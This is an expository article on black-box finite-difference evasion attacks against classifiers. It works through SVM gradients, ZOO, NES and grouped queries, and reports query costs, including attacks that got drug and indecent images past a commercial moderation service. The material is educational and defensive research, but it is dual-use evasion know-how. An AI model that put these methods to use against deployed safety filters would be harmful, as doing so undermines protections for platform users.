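# Finite-difference attacks on random forests and support vector machines, and whether hiding a classifier protects it

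## What can be hidden about a classifier, and what does an attacker still see?

A classifier is a program, such as a spam filter, malware detector or face-recognition system, that assigns an input to one of several classes. It works on a list of numbers that describe the input, called features. An attacker can often get the answer they want by changing the input slightly. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, traces the first work on this to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen edits got spam past simple filters and left the message readable.

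Many methods for finding such edits use the classifier's gradient, a list of slopes that show how fast and in which direction the output changes as each feature changes. Finite-difference attacks don't need access to the gradient, because the attacker can submit inputs and estimate the slopes from the differences in the outputs. An owner might hope to stop this by hiding the classifier or by choosing a kind with no useful slopes, such as a random forest. How much either step hinders an attacker depends on what the classifier computes and how much of that is visible from outside.

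### Scores and boundaries

Take a spam filter with two features: $x_1$, the number of links per hundred words, and $x_2$, the number of names per hundred words that the recipient knows. Suppose the filter computes

$$g(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 - 3$$

and marks a message as spam when the result is zero or more. A message with 4 links and 2 known names per hundred words gets $8 - 2 - 3 = 3$, so it is spam. The 3 is the score. The class is what remains once the filter has compared the score with its threshold, and it contains much less information: a message with a score of 0.1 and one with a score of 30 are both just "spam". Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, treat this arrangement, a continuous score with a threshold, as the typical one.

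The decision boundary is the set of inputs with a score of exactly zero. Here it is a straight line when links are plotted on one axis and names on the other. The gradient of this filter is $(2, -1)$ everywhere. Removing one link per hundred words lowers the score by 2, and adding one known name lowers it by 1. Knowing this would help a spammer evade the filter.

### How four kinds of model compute a score

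A decision tree is a series of comparisons, each between one feature and one threshold. *Decision Trees*, a page in the manual of the Python library scikit-learn, shows a small tree that sorts iris flowers. If the petal is at most 0.80 cm wide, the flower goes to class 0. If it is wider than 0.80 cm but at most 1.75 cm, the flower goes to class 1, and anything wider goes to class 2. Every route ends in a leaf, and the score for a class is the fraction of training examples in that leaf that belong to the class. The score is therefore constant between thresholds and can change only when a feature crosses one. For example, petals 0.9 cm and 1.7 cm wide get identical scores, but the score jumps as the width passes 1.75 cm.

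A random forest combines many trees. Each tree grows from its own random draw of the training examples, and the training program often considers only a random subset of the features at each split, so the trees make somewhat different mistakes and some of these cancel out. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) originally defined the method with each tree casting one vote for a class, while the version in scikit-learn's *Ensembles* averages the trees' leaf fractions. If three trees give a message spam fractions of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, they vote two to one against spam, but the average is 0.57, so the averaging forest marks it as spam. Averaging can also give an attacker a finer score, because the score from a hundred voting trees can only move in steps of 0.01, while averaged fractions can take many more values. When the trees grow to full depth, though, most leaves contain a single class, and where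 the fractions are all 0 or 1, averaging gives the same result as voting.

Boosted trees also consist of many trees, usually small ones, but the training program builds them in sequence and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. Each leaf holds a positive or negative number, and the model adds up one leaf value from each tree. For a two-class problem, it then passes the sum through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Leaf values of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.1 add up to 1.2, which becomes a probability of about 0.77. The method is usually called gradient boosting, but the gradient is that of the training error with respect to the model's output, and only the training program uses it. The sum of the trees is still a step function of the input, as it is for a single tree.

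A support vector machine (SVM) compares the input with certain training examples, its support vectors. scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines* gives the score as

$$g(x) = \sum_{i} y_i \alpha_i K(x_i, x) + b$$

where $x_i$ is a support vector, $y_i$ is its class ($+1$ or $-1$), $\alpha_i$ is the weight it received in training, $b$ is a constant and $K$ is the kernel, a measure of similarity. The sign of $g$ gives the class. With a linear kernel the sum collapses to one weight per feature plus a constant, and the spam filter above has exactly that form. With a radial kernel, $K(x_i, x) = \exp(-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2)$, the similarity is 1 when the two points coincide and dies away with distance, at a rate that $\gamma$ sets. For $\gamma = 0.5$ it is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. Each support vector thus raises or lowers the score in its own neighbourhood, the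 boundary can curve, and the score has a slope at every point.

An SVM chooses a class using a score that is not a probability. scikit-learn can convert scores to probabilities by fitting a second small model to them, but according to its manual, the probability may contradict the class. For example, the SVM can assign an input to the positive class even though its probability is below 0.5. When a service outputs a "probability", an attacker may therefore be seeing a processed version of the score that determines the class.

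### Adversarial examples as a search

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. "Slightly" has to carry some weight in that definition, since a spammer who rewrites an advertisement into a genuine letter from a friend has not fooled anything. The usual way to make it precise is as a search for the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that alters the class $f$:

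$$\min_{\delta} \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x + \delta) \neq f(x)$$

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits Szegedy and colleagues with the term "adversarial example" and with a search of this type, in which the attacker also chooses which wrong class to aim for. Biggio and colleagues instead fix the largest change the attacker is allowed to make and look within that limit for the input with the lowest score. They do this because an input that has only just crossed the boundary stops working as soon as the owner moves the threshold slightly, while one well past the boundary still works.

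Both versions need a way to measure the size of a change, and four measures are common:

- $L_0$ counts the features that changed.
- $L_1$ adds up the sizes of the changes.
- $L_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single feature.

The spam message with 4 links and 2 known names per hundred words, which has a score of 3, shows how much the choice matters. Each change in the table lowers its score to exactly zero, so any slight further change in the same direction gets it past the classifier.

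| Change to links | Change to names | $L_0$ | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| −1.2 | +0.6 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.34 | 1.2 |
| −1 | +1 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |

The first change is the smallest by $L_0$ and $L_1$, the second by $L_2$, and the third by $L_\infty$. So a statement that a classifier resists changes up to some size means little unless it specifies the distance. The size also depends on units, because counting links per thousand words would make every change to that feature look ten times larger. Biggio and colleagues want the distance to reflect how much the change hurts the attacker. A spammer, for instance, can alter only so many words before the message loses its point.

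### Levels of access

An attacker with white-box access sees the whole model, including the thresholds in the trees or the weights and support vectors of the SVM, and can run a private copy without ever querying the owner. Usage varies on whether the term also covers the training data. The definitions in NIST and in Biggio and Roli include the data, but researchers also study attackers who have only the model. Anyone who has a radial-kernel SVM has some of its training data, because the support vectors are training examples.

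Black-box access means that the attacker can submit inputs and read outputs, as any customer of a cloud prediction service can. The output may include the score or, with label-only access, just the chosen class. NIST accordingly divides black-box attacks into score-based and decision-based attacks. An attacker may also send no queries and instead train a substitute model to do the same job, hoping that adversarial examples made for the substitute will transfer, meaning that they will fool the hidden classifier too.

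| Access | What the attacker reads | Model type | Parameters | Training data | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | the model itself | visible | visible | visible in the strict definition | visible |
| Black-box with scores | class and score for each query | hidden | hidden | hidden | partly known |
| Black-box, label-only | class for each query | hidden | hidden | hidden | partly known |
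| No queries | nothing from the classifier | hidden | hidden | hidden | partly known |

These rows are the pure cases. An attacker can also have many queries and little background knowledge, or the reverse. Biggio and colleagues study an attacker who knows the features and the type of classifier but not its parameters or training data, and who gathers similar data elsewhere, for example by recording network traffic. Without sending a query, this attacker may know more about the model than a customer who has sent thousands. Such mixed cases are commonly called gray-box.

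The features are listed as "partly known" even where the owner has published nothing. Biggio and Roli object to the claim, made in some of the black-box literature, that an attack can succeed without any real knowledge of the system. An attacker at least knows what task the service is advertised to perform. The attacker must also have some idea which changes affect the features, or they will learn nothing from their queries. In Biggio and Roli's example, a malware detector runs a program and watches its behaviour, so padding the file with code that never executes does not change the output. An image classifier's features are the pixels, so there is little to hide. An attacker can also infer something about the training data from the task. A network that tells animals apart must have learned from pictures of those animals, even if nobody outside knows which pictures.

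This argument is convincing for images but weaker for something like a fraud detector, where the owner may compute hundreds of features from account records that the attacker has never seen. In that case, "partly known" could mean that the attacker knows very little. An owner can reliably hide only the exact parameters, the exact training examples, usually the model type, and the score if the service returns only a class.

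### Two reasons to feel safe

An owner who expects attackers to need a gradient may feel safe either because the attacker cannot see the model and so cannot calculate its gradient, or because the model has no gradient to follow, even for someone with full access to it. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forests* (2019), which proposes forests as a protection, mentions both cases when it describes black-box attacks as a response to systems that are not differentiable or whose parameters are inaccessible.

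Whether a classifier is hidden is independent of whether its gradient is useful to an attacker. A hidden linear SVM has a useful gradient, but the attacker cannot look it up. A published forest can be inspected in full, yet its gradient is still no help, and a hidden forest has both protections. Saying that a forest has "no gradient" is slightly imprecise. Its score is constant between jumps, so the gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it does not exist. A forest therefore technically satisfies the assumption in the gradient attack of Biggio and colleagues that the score is differentiable almost everywhere, but an attacker who follows a zero gradient does not move. Biggio and colleagues left scores that are not smooth enough to future work.

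Hiding a classifier to protect it is a form of security by obscurity, which means relying on the attacker's ignorance of how a system works. Any protection that comes from a random forest's flatness is different, at least in part, because publishing the forest does not make it less flat. Cryptographers traditionally assume that the attacker knows how the system works. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a cipher must not depend on the secrecy of its design, and the modern form of his principle is that a system should remain secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A cipher's key is short, and its users can replace it if it leaks. A classifier has a model type, parameters, training data and features, and it is not obvious that any of them could serve as a key.

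## How does an attacker estimate a gradient from outputs alone?

An attacker can estimate the gradient of a hidden classifier if the classifier returns scores. The attacker raises one feature slightly, submits the changed input and measures how much the score changes, then does the same for each of the other features. The change in the score divided by the change in the feature is called a finite difference. The true slope is the limit of this ratio as the change in the feature shrinks to zero. A change of zero would reveal nothing, so the attacker has to accept an approximation, which takes at least one query per feature.

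### Two formulas and their cost

Write $g(x)$ for the score and $e_i$ for the change that adds 1 to feature $i$ and leaves the others alone. The forward difference estimates the slope for feature $i$ as

$$\frac{g(x + he_i) - g(x)}{h}$$

and the central difference looks the same distance in both directions:

$$\frac{g(x + he_i) - g(x - he_i)}{2h}$$

The difference step $h$ sets how far apart the two inputs are. Forward differences use the same $g(x)$ for every feature, so a full gradient for $d$ features takes $d + 1$ queries. Central differences need two new queries per feature, or $2d$ in total.

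On a linear score, both formulas are exact for any $h$. For the spam message with a score of 3, adding half a link raises the score to 4, and $(4 - 3)/0.5 = 2$ is the correct slope. The formulas give different estimates when the score curves. Suppose the filter passes its result through a sigmoid and returns a probability of 0.953 for the same message. The true slope for links is then 0.0904, and the formulas give the following estimates.

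| $h$ | Forward | Central |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0589 | 0.1012 |
| 0.1 | 0.0826 | 0.0908 |

Making the step five times smaller cuts the forward error about fourfold and the central error about 25-fold.

### Choosing the step

On that evidence an attacker should make $h$ as small as possible. What stops them is that services round their scores. To see where the balance lies, expand the score on either side of $x$ along one feature:

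$$g(x \pm h) = g(x) \pm h g'(x) + \frac{h^2}{2} g''(x) \pm \frac{h^3}{6} g'''(\cdot)$$

where the last term takes the third derivative at some point between $x$ and $x \pm h$. Subtracting one expansion from the other removes $g(x)$ and the $h^2$ term. After division by $2h$, what remains is the slope plus an error of at most $Mh^2/6$, where $M$ is the largest value of the third derivative nearby.

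Now let each returned score be off by up to $e$. The difference of two scores can be off by $2e$, and dividing by $2h$ turns that into $e/h$. The total error is at most

$$\frac{Mh^2}{6} + \frac{e}{h}$$

The first term grows with $h$ and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative $Mh/3 - e/h^2$ to zero gives the best step, $h = (3e/M)^{1/3}$.

A service that rounds to three decimals has $e = 0.0005$. With $M = 1$, the best step is about 0.11, which is far larger than one might expect.

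| $h$ | Error from curvature | Error from rounding | Total at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0000002 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.00002 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.11 | 0.0020 | 0.0045 | 0.0066 |
| 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.001 | 0.043 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.0005 | 0.167 |

At a step of 0.001, the two rounded scores are usually identical, so the estimated slope is zero. When they differ, they differ by at least 0.001, and the estimate is 0.5 or more. For forward differences, with a second derivative of at most 1, the same calculation gives a best step of 0.045 and an error of up to 0.045, about seven times that of the central formula at its best step.

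The attacker doesn't know $M$ and so can't calculate the best step exactly, but using a step twice or half that size raises the bound by less than 70%. The analysis assumes a smooth score, so it does not apply to a forest, whose score has flat regions and jumps.

### The attack loop

With a way to estimate slopes, the rest of the attack is the same as for someone who has the model:

1. Choose a loss, a number that the attacker can compute from the returned scores and that falls as the attack gets closer to success.
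2. Estimate the slope of the loss for each feature.
3. Move each feature a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Clip the result, so that no feature ends up further from its original value than the allowed size of the perturbation, or outside its valid range.
5. Repeat until the class changes or the queries run out.

For the two-class spam filter, the attacker can use the score as the loss. Suppose the message starts with 4 links and 2 known names, each step changes each feature by 0.5, and neither feature may end up more than 1.2 from its starting value. Central differences give slopes of 2 for links and −1 for names, so the attacker removes links and adds names. The first step gives 3.5 links and 2.5 names, with a score of 1.5. The second gives 3 of each, with a score of 0, which still counts as spam. The third would give 2.5 links and 3.5 names, but clipping to the 1.2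 limit makes it 2.8 and 3.2. The score is then −0.6, and the message gets through. The attacker used four queries for each gradient and one to check each result, 15 in all. Forward differences would have needed only 10, because the check on one step also provides the starting score for the next.

With more than two classes, the usual loss is the difference between two log-probabilities. In an untargeted attack, where any wrong class will do, it is the log-probability of the original class minus the highest log-probability among the other classes. In a targeted attack, where the attacker wants one particular wrong class, it is the highest log-probability among the non-target classes minus that of the target. Either attack succeeds when the loss drops below zero.

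The attack uses the logarithm because when a classifier gives one class nearly all the probability, small changes to the input hardly change the probabilities. In the spam example, the slope for links was 2 on the raw score but only 0.09 on the probability. Taking $\ln(0.953/0.047)$ recovers the raw score of 3, apart from rounding, so an attacker who gets enough decimals can undo the owner's sigmoid.

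The loop also tolerates inaccurate estimates. The version above uses only the sign of each slope, and an error of 0.0066 can't change the sign of a slope larger than that in magnitude. The signs are harder to estimate for an image, because the loss depends a little on each of many thousands of pixels and the individual slopes can be tiny.

### ZOO: one pixel at a time

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) applied central differences to neural networks that classify images. The name stands for zeroth order optimization, which means minimizing a function using its values but not its derivatives. The largest target was Inception-v3, a network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Its input is 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, so $d = 268{,}203$. Central differences need two evaluations per coordinate, or 536,406 for one full gradient. At tens of milliseconds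 per evaluation, a single step would take hours, and an attack may need hundreds of steps.

Chen and colleagues reduced the number of queries by not computing full gradients. In each iteration, they chose 128 pixel values, estimated their slopes with 256 queries and updated only those values. They set the size of each update with Adam, a standard optimization method that keeps running averages of past slopes. They also tried Newton's method, which needs second derivatives. They could estimate these as $(g(x + he_i) - 2g(x) + g(x - he_i))/h^2$ with only one extra query per iteration, for $g(x)$, because the slope estimates already use the other two values. Adam was generally faster.

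For large images, the attack searches for a coarse perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to the size of the image, which reduces the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072. If progress stalls, it moves to 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128. At these finer sizes, it also picks pixels more often from regions where earlier changes were large, usually around the main object.

ZOO differs from the loop above only in that it minimizes the squared $L_2$ size of the perturbation plus a multiple of the loss, instead of clipping the perturbation to a fixed size. This formulation comes from a strong white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner, so ZOO can be compared directly with an attack that uses the true gradient. On MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, ZOO succeeded in 100% of untargeted attacks and 98.9% of targeted ones, while the white-box attack succeeded in 100% of both.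 ZOO's average untargeted perturbation was 1.50, compared with 1.48 for the white-box attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, ZOO succeeded in 100% of untargeted attacks and 96.8% of targeted ones. On these images, hiding the network meant that the attacker needed more time and queries, but it reduced the success rate only slightly.

The result was weaker on Inception-v3, where ZOO fooled the network on 88.9% of 150 images with perturbations about three times as large as the white-box attack needed. The limit of 1,500 iterations amounts to 384,000 queries per image. Chen and colleagues also tried a deliberately hard targeted attack, making the network label a bagel as a grand piano. It first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. The attack failed without the gradual move to finer perturbations, and it took about 2,200 more iterations without the preference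 for important pixels. This comparison rests on a single image, so it is only a rough guide to how much each technique contributes.

These experiments used a step size of $h = 0.0001$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about a fortieth of one grey level, too small a change for an ordinary image file to store. This step size suits an attacker who can feed raw numbers to a model that returns unrounded scores.

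### Measuring features in groups

Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, used the loop in the form given above, with sign steps and an $L_\infty$ limit, and looked for a cheaper way to fill in the gradient. Their main answer is to divide the features at random into groups of $k$ and shift a whole group at once. If $v$ is 1 for the features in the group and 0 elsewhere, then

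$$\frac{g(x + hv) - g(x - hv)}{2hk}$$

estimates the average slope in the group, and the attacker uses that average for every member. A gradient now costs about $2d/k$ queries.

The drawback of grouping features is that their slopes can cancel. If the spam filter's two features form one group, their slopes of 2 and −1 average 0.5, so the attacker lowers both links and known names. Lowering known names raises the score, but lowering links reduces it by more, so the score still falls. In general, a small step against a group's average slope never raises the loss, although it may reduce it very little.

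Bhagoji and colleagues tested groups of 8 on networks for MNIST, which has 784 features, and CIFAR-10, which has 3,072. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 for MNIST, a generous limit given that 0.5 is enough to turn any image solid grey. For CIFAR-10 the limit was 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The results for untargeted attacks were:

| Method | MNIST success | MNIST queries | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 queries |
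|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, every feature | 92.9% | 1,568 | 86.0% | 6,144 |
| One step, groups of 8 | 61.5% | 196 | 66.8% | 768 |
| Repeated steps, every feature | 100% | 62,720 | 100% | 61,440 |
| Repeated steps, groups of 8 | 98.4% | 8,000 | 99.0% | 7,680 |
| Repeated steps, one random direction each | 96.7% | 8,000 | 88.0% | 7,680 |
| Particle swarm | 84.1% | 10,000 | 89.2% | 7,700 |

Particle swarm is a general search method that moves many candidate solutions around, guided by the best ones found so far. Grouping weakens a single-step attack a lot but hardly affects one with many steps, probably because the attack draws new groups at each step, so a pixel that moved the wrong way in one step can move back in the next. White-box attacks with repeated steps also reached 100% on both sets. Bhagoji and colleagues count about 1.5 million queries per image for ZOO on MNIST and 510,000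 on CIFAR-10, 192 and 67 times as many as for the attack with groups.

A second method replaces the random groups with principal components, the directions in which a collection of images varies most. It did better than random groups when the attacker took only one step, but it requires a set of images similar to the training data.

The same researchers attacked two models of Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition over the internet. Using groups of pixels and about 200 queries per image, they got 20 of their 21 test images (95.2%) past a model that flags indecent pictures. The other model, used for content moderation, initially classified a photograph of a syringe and a white powder as drugs with full confidence. After 197 queries, it classified the altered photograph as "safe" with a confidence of 0.67.

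They also attacked adversarially trained networks, whose training sets include adversarial examples with their correct labels. The next table compares repeated central differences over every feature with the equivalent white-box attack.

| Network and source of its adversarial examples | White-box success | Finite-difference success |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, single-step attacks | 78.5% | 76.5% |
| MNIST, single-step attacks on several networks | 96.2% | 96.4% |
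| MNIST, repeated-step attacks | 11.0% | 11.6% |
| CIFAR-10, repeated-step attacks | 57.3% | 54.6% |

In each row, the black-box and white-box attacks succeed at nearly the same rate. Where the black-box attack fails, the white-box attack fails too, so the resistance comes from the training rather than from hiding the parameters. The training that made the last network resistant also lowered its accuracy on ordinary test images to 79.1%, compared with 92.4% for the same design with normal training.

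Rounding the probabilities to two decimals was an effective countermeasure in tests by Bhagoji and colleagues, where no version of the attack succeeded more than 28.0% of the time. But they kept the attack's settings unchanged, including a difference step of 0.01, whereas the formula above gives a step of about 0.25 for two-decimal scores with $M = 1$. Rounding also turns small probabilities into zeros, which have no usable logarithm. An attacker who adapted to the rounding might do considerably better, but Bhagoji and colleagues left that test to later work.

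### Random directions

An attacker can also shift all the features at once, each by its own random amount. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, took this approach from natural evolution strategies (NES), a family of methods for optimizing a function without its derivatives. The attacker draws $n$ random directions $u_1, \dots, u_n$, with every component from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and computes

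$$\hat{\nabla} g = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{g(x + hu_j) - g(x - hu_j)}{2h}\, u_j$$

Each fraction is a central difference, which measures how fast the score changes along $u_j$ and is positive if the score rises in that direction. Multiplying it by $u_j$ gives a vector that points towards higher scores, and the sum averages these vectors. For small $h$, the average approaches the true gradient as the number of directions grows, because the random components are independent and their errors cancel. For larger $h$, it approaches the gradient of a smoothed version of the score, in which each value is an average over the neighbourhood.

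The estimate takes $2n$ queries, and $n$ no longer depends on the number of features, but the result can be very noisy. With 25 pairs of queries on an image the size of Inception-v3's input, the estimate is almost entirely noise. If all the pixels have slopes of similar size, it has the correct sign for about 50.4% of them. Across 268,203 pixels, that is still about 2,000 more correct signs than incorrect ones. The same 50 queries would give the exact slopes of only 25 pixels. An $L_\infty$ limit lets every pixel move by the same amount, so moving all of them, with slightly more than half in the right direction, achieves far more than moving 25 correctly.

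In practice the gain was large. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018), the later version of the same work, reports targeted attacks on Inception-v3 that changed each pixel by at most 0.05. They succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries. The paper cites a Clarifai price of at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price, a typical attack would cost about $22 and a million-query attack about $2,400.

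This seems to conflict with the results of Bhagoji and colleagues, who found random directions less successful than groups of pixels for the same number of queries. But they took a step after each direction, while Ilyas and colleagues used 50 samples for each estimate. Bhagoji and colleagues also used much smaller images, which leaves less to gain from an estimate that doesn't need more queries as the number of features grows. Neither result shows that one method is always better.

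### Query costs in 2026

Attacks on undefended image classifiers now often need hundreds of queries, and sometimes fewer than a hundred. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) measured several attacks on ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, as a baseline for its defence. The attacks were untargeted and could change each pixel by at most 0.05, using at most 10,000 queries per image.

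| Attack | How it uses the scores | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-signSGD | forward differences along random directions | 79.2% | 1,615 |
| NES | central differences along random directions | 99.3% | 1,406 |
| Bandits | differences that refine the previous estimate | 99.6% | 428 |
| SignHunter | searches for the signs of the slopes only | 100% | 314 |
| Square | tries random square patches and keeps those that help | 100% | 74 |

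The averages cover only successful attacks, so any method that fails on hard images looks more efficient than it is. They also can't be compared with the 11,550 queries reported by Ilyas and colleagues, whose attack had the harder task of forcing one particular wrong class. But NES appears in both experiments, and 1,406 queries is a fair indication of how many queries finite differences need when any wrong class will do.

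Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give the formulas for the first two attacks in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*. The main difference is that NES tests a step both ways along each direction, while ZO-signSGD tests a step one way and compares the result with the starting point. The error analysis would predict the gap in success between them, though other settings may have contributed. Chen and colleagues also note that attacks on pixels can still take thousands of queries per image. Their own attack uses 720, and changes the image through a generative model instead of adding noise to the pixels.

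*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with a stricter budget of 1,000 queries, the Square attack still had success rates of 99.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.5% on ImageNet under an $L_\infty$ limit. Under an $L_2$ limit, the CIFAR-10 rate fell to 87.8% and the average number of queries rose from 112 to 466. Claims about how many queries an attack needs should therefore state which distance limit was used, just as claims about robustness should.

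Square, the attack in the table that needs the fewest queries, does not estimate a gradient. It changes a random patch of the image and keeps the change only if the loss falls. For images, then, attackers who can see scores now have a method that takes fewer queries than finite differences. An owner who made gradients impossible to estimate would still be exposed to attacks like Square, which only require checking whether each change lowered the loss.

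### Does the type of model matter?

All the measurements above come from neural networks, mostly ones for images, but the procedure doesn't depend on a network's internal structure. The attacker only needs a numerical input they can change and a score that changes in response. *ZOO* notes that its attack could in principle be used on other classifiers with the same kind of input and output, and that it used neural networks because of their accuracy on images.

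Estimating a gradient should take far fewer queries on the data people typically use with SVMs and forests. Much of it comes in tables with tens or hundreds of features, so the query-saving methods of ZOO and its successors are hardly necessary. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) describes an attack that changes 20 features in records of network traffic. A full gradient by forward differences takes 21 queries, so an attack of 20 steps takes 420. Those queries went to a substitute model rather than the target, but the number would be the same for either. For a classifier of this size, an attacker with access to scores can feasibly measure every slope at every step, provided the score has slopes to measure.

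## Why do finite differences work on SVMs, and when do they fail?

The score of an SVM with a linear or radial kernel has a slope at every point, so in principle finite differences can always measure it. With a linear kernel, the measurement is exact, and a few queries are enough to reconstruct the whole model. With a radial kernel, the slope shrinks with distance from the support vectors, so an attacker who follows it can stall or move away from the boundary even though an adversarial example exists nearby.

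### Linear SVMs

The linear SVM $g(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5$ gives the input $(0.3, 0.4)$ a score of 0.7. Raising the first feature by $h = 0.1$ gives a score of 0.9, and raising the second instead gives 0.6. The forward differences are $(0.9 - 0.7)/0.1 = 2$ and $(0.6 - 0.7)/0.1 = -1$, which are the model's weights.

The attacker can also use the weights to calculate the distance to the boundary. Moving directly against the gradient lowers the score by $\sqrt{5}$ per unit of distance, so the nearest boundary point is $0.7/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.31$ away, at $(0.02, 0.54)$. Under an $L_\infty$ limit, every feature can move by the full amount at once, so the score falls by 3 per unit and a change of about 0.23 in each feature is enough to reach the boundary.

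The same three scores also give the constant, because $0.7 - 2 \times 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.5$, so three queries recover every parameter of a model with two features. A model with $d$ features needs $d + 1$ queries, because it has $d + 1$ unknowns and each score gives one equation. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied logistic regression models, which pass a linear score through a sigmoid, by undoing the sigmoid and solving the equations. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. An SVM that returns its raw score is easier to copy because there is no sigmoid to undo.

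Rounding the scores hardly protects a linear SVM. A linear score has no curvature, so the attacker can use as large a step as the service accepts, and a larger step reduces the error that rounding causes in the gradient estimate. With scores rounded to three decimals and $h = 1$, a central difference is off by at most 0.0005.

Once the attacker has the weights, they can find out whether an attack is possible. Ranzato and Zanella (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, show that there is an exact test for a linear SVM with two classes. The attacker moves every feature to whichever end of its allowed range lowers the score, then checks whether the class changes. In the example, a limit of 0.2 per feature leaves a score of $0.7 - 0.6 = 0.1$, so no adversarial example exists. A limit of 0.25 gives −0.05, so one does. The distance to the boundary protects a linear SVM,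 while hiding the model only adds $d + 1$ queries to the attack.

### How a radial kernel loses its slope

The score of a radial SVM is a constant $b$ plus the similarities to the support vectors $x_i$, each multiplied by its weight $\alpha_i$ and class $y_i$. Its gradient is

$$\nabla g(x) = -2\gamma \sum_i y_i \alpha_i e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2} (x - x_i)$$

A step against the gradient moves the input away from support vectors of the positive class and towards those of the negative class. Each support vector's influence depends on its similarity to the input, which falls very quickly with distance. The following values are for one support vector with a weight of 1 and $\gamma = 10$.

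| Distance | Similarity | Size of slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.62 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.082 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.000045 | 0.0009 |
| 1.5 | 0.0000000002 | 0.000000005 |

Far from every support vector, the score is almost $b$ and the gradient is almost zero. This is less of a problem for an attacker who has the model, because the attack of Biggio and colleagues rescales each gradient to length 1, so even a tiny slope gives a usable direction. An attacker who relies on returned scores sees only the decimals that the service provides. At a distance of 1 from a support vector, a central difference with $h = 0.1$ compares similarities of 0.0003 and 0.000006. With three decimals, both scores usually round to the same number, and the estimated slope is zero.

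### Stalling and going the wrong way

Two support vectors on a single feature are enough to show what can go wrong. Put a malicious one at 0 and a benign one at 3, give each a weight of 1, and set $b = 0.1$:

$$g(x) = e^{-10x^2} - e^{-10(x-3)^2} + 0.1$$

The score is positive, which means malicious, everywhere except within 0.48 of the benign support vector. Suppose the attacker moves 0.1 at a time in whichever direction lowers the score.

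| $\gamma$ | Start | Slope from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | exact gradient | moves right and crosses the boundary at 2.52 |
| 10 | 0.1 | scores with three decimals, $h = 0.1$ | moves right and stops at about 1 |
| 10 | −0.1 | exact gradient | moves left for ever, with the score settling at 0.1 |
| 0.25 | −0.1 | exact gradient | moves right and crosses the boundary at 1.62 |

Between about 0.97 and 2.03, both rounded scores are 0.100, so an attacker who stops at 1 measures a slope of zero. A longer difference step can reveal the slope. At 1.5, with $h = 0.7$, the two scores are 0.102 and 0.098, which shows that the score falls to the right. But no single step suits the whole route. Near a support vector with $\gamma = 10$, the third derivative can reach about 123, and the formula for the best step gives only 0.023. An attacker would do well to start with a short step and lengthen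 it whenever the differences are zero.

Better measurements would not rescue the attacker who starts at −0.1 with $\gamma = 10$. The only support vector near enough to matter is the malicious one, and the quickest way to lower the score is to move directly away from it, which is also away from the benign region. With $b = -0.1$ the same walk would succeed, because the flat region would then count as benign. With $\gamma = 0.25$ the influence of the benign support vector reaches as far as the starting point and turns the gradient around. (The example keeps the weights fixed. In practice, training with a different $\gamma$ would change them too.)

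### Pulling the search towards the other class

Biggio and colleagues anticipated this problem and changed what the attacker minimizes:

$$F(x) = g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i \text{ benign}} k\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{s}\right)$$

The sum runs over $n$ benign examples the attacker has collected, and it is large where those examples are dense. The parameter $s$ sets how far each example's influence extends, and $\lambda$ sets the sum's weight. The sum is called the mimicry term because it makes the input resemble real members of the other class. It can give the attack a direction where the SVM's own score is flat, and the attacker can compute it without querying the SVM.

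They tested the attack on detectors of malicious PDF files, using 500 malicious and 500 benign files, half of them for training. The features were counts of about 100 keywords in each file's structure. Deleting content tends to break a PDF but adding content is easy, so the attacker could only increase the counts. Each detector's threshold allowed false alarms on 0.5% of benign files.

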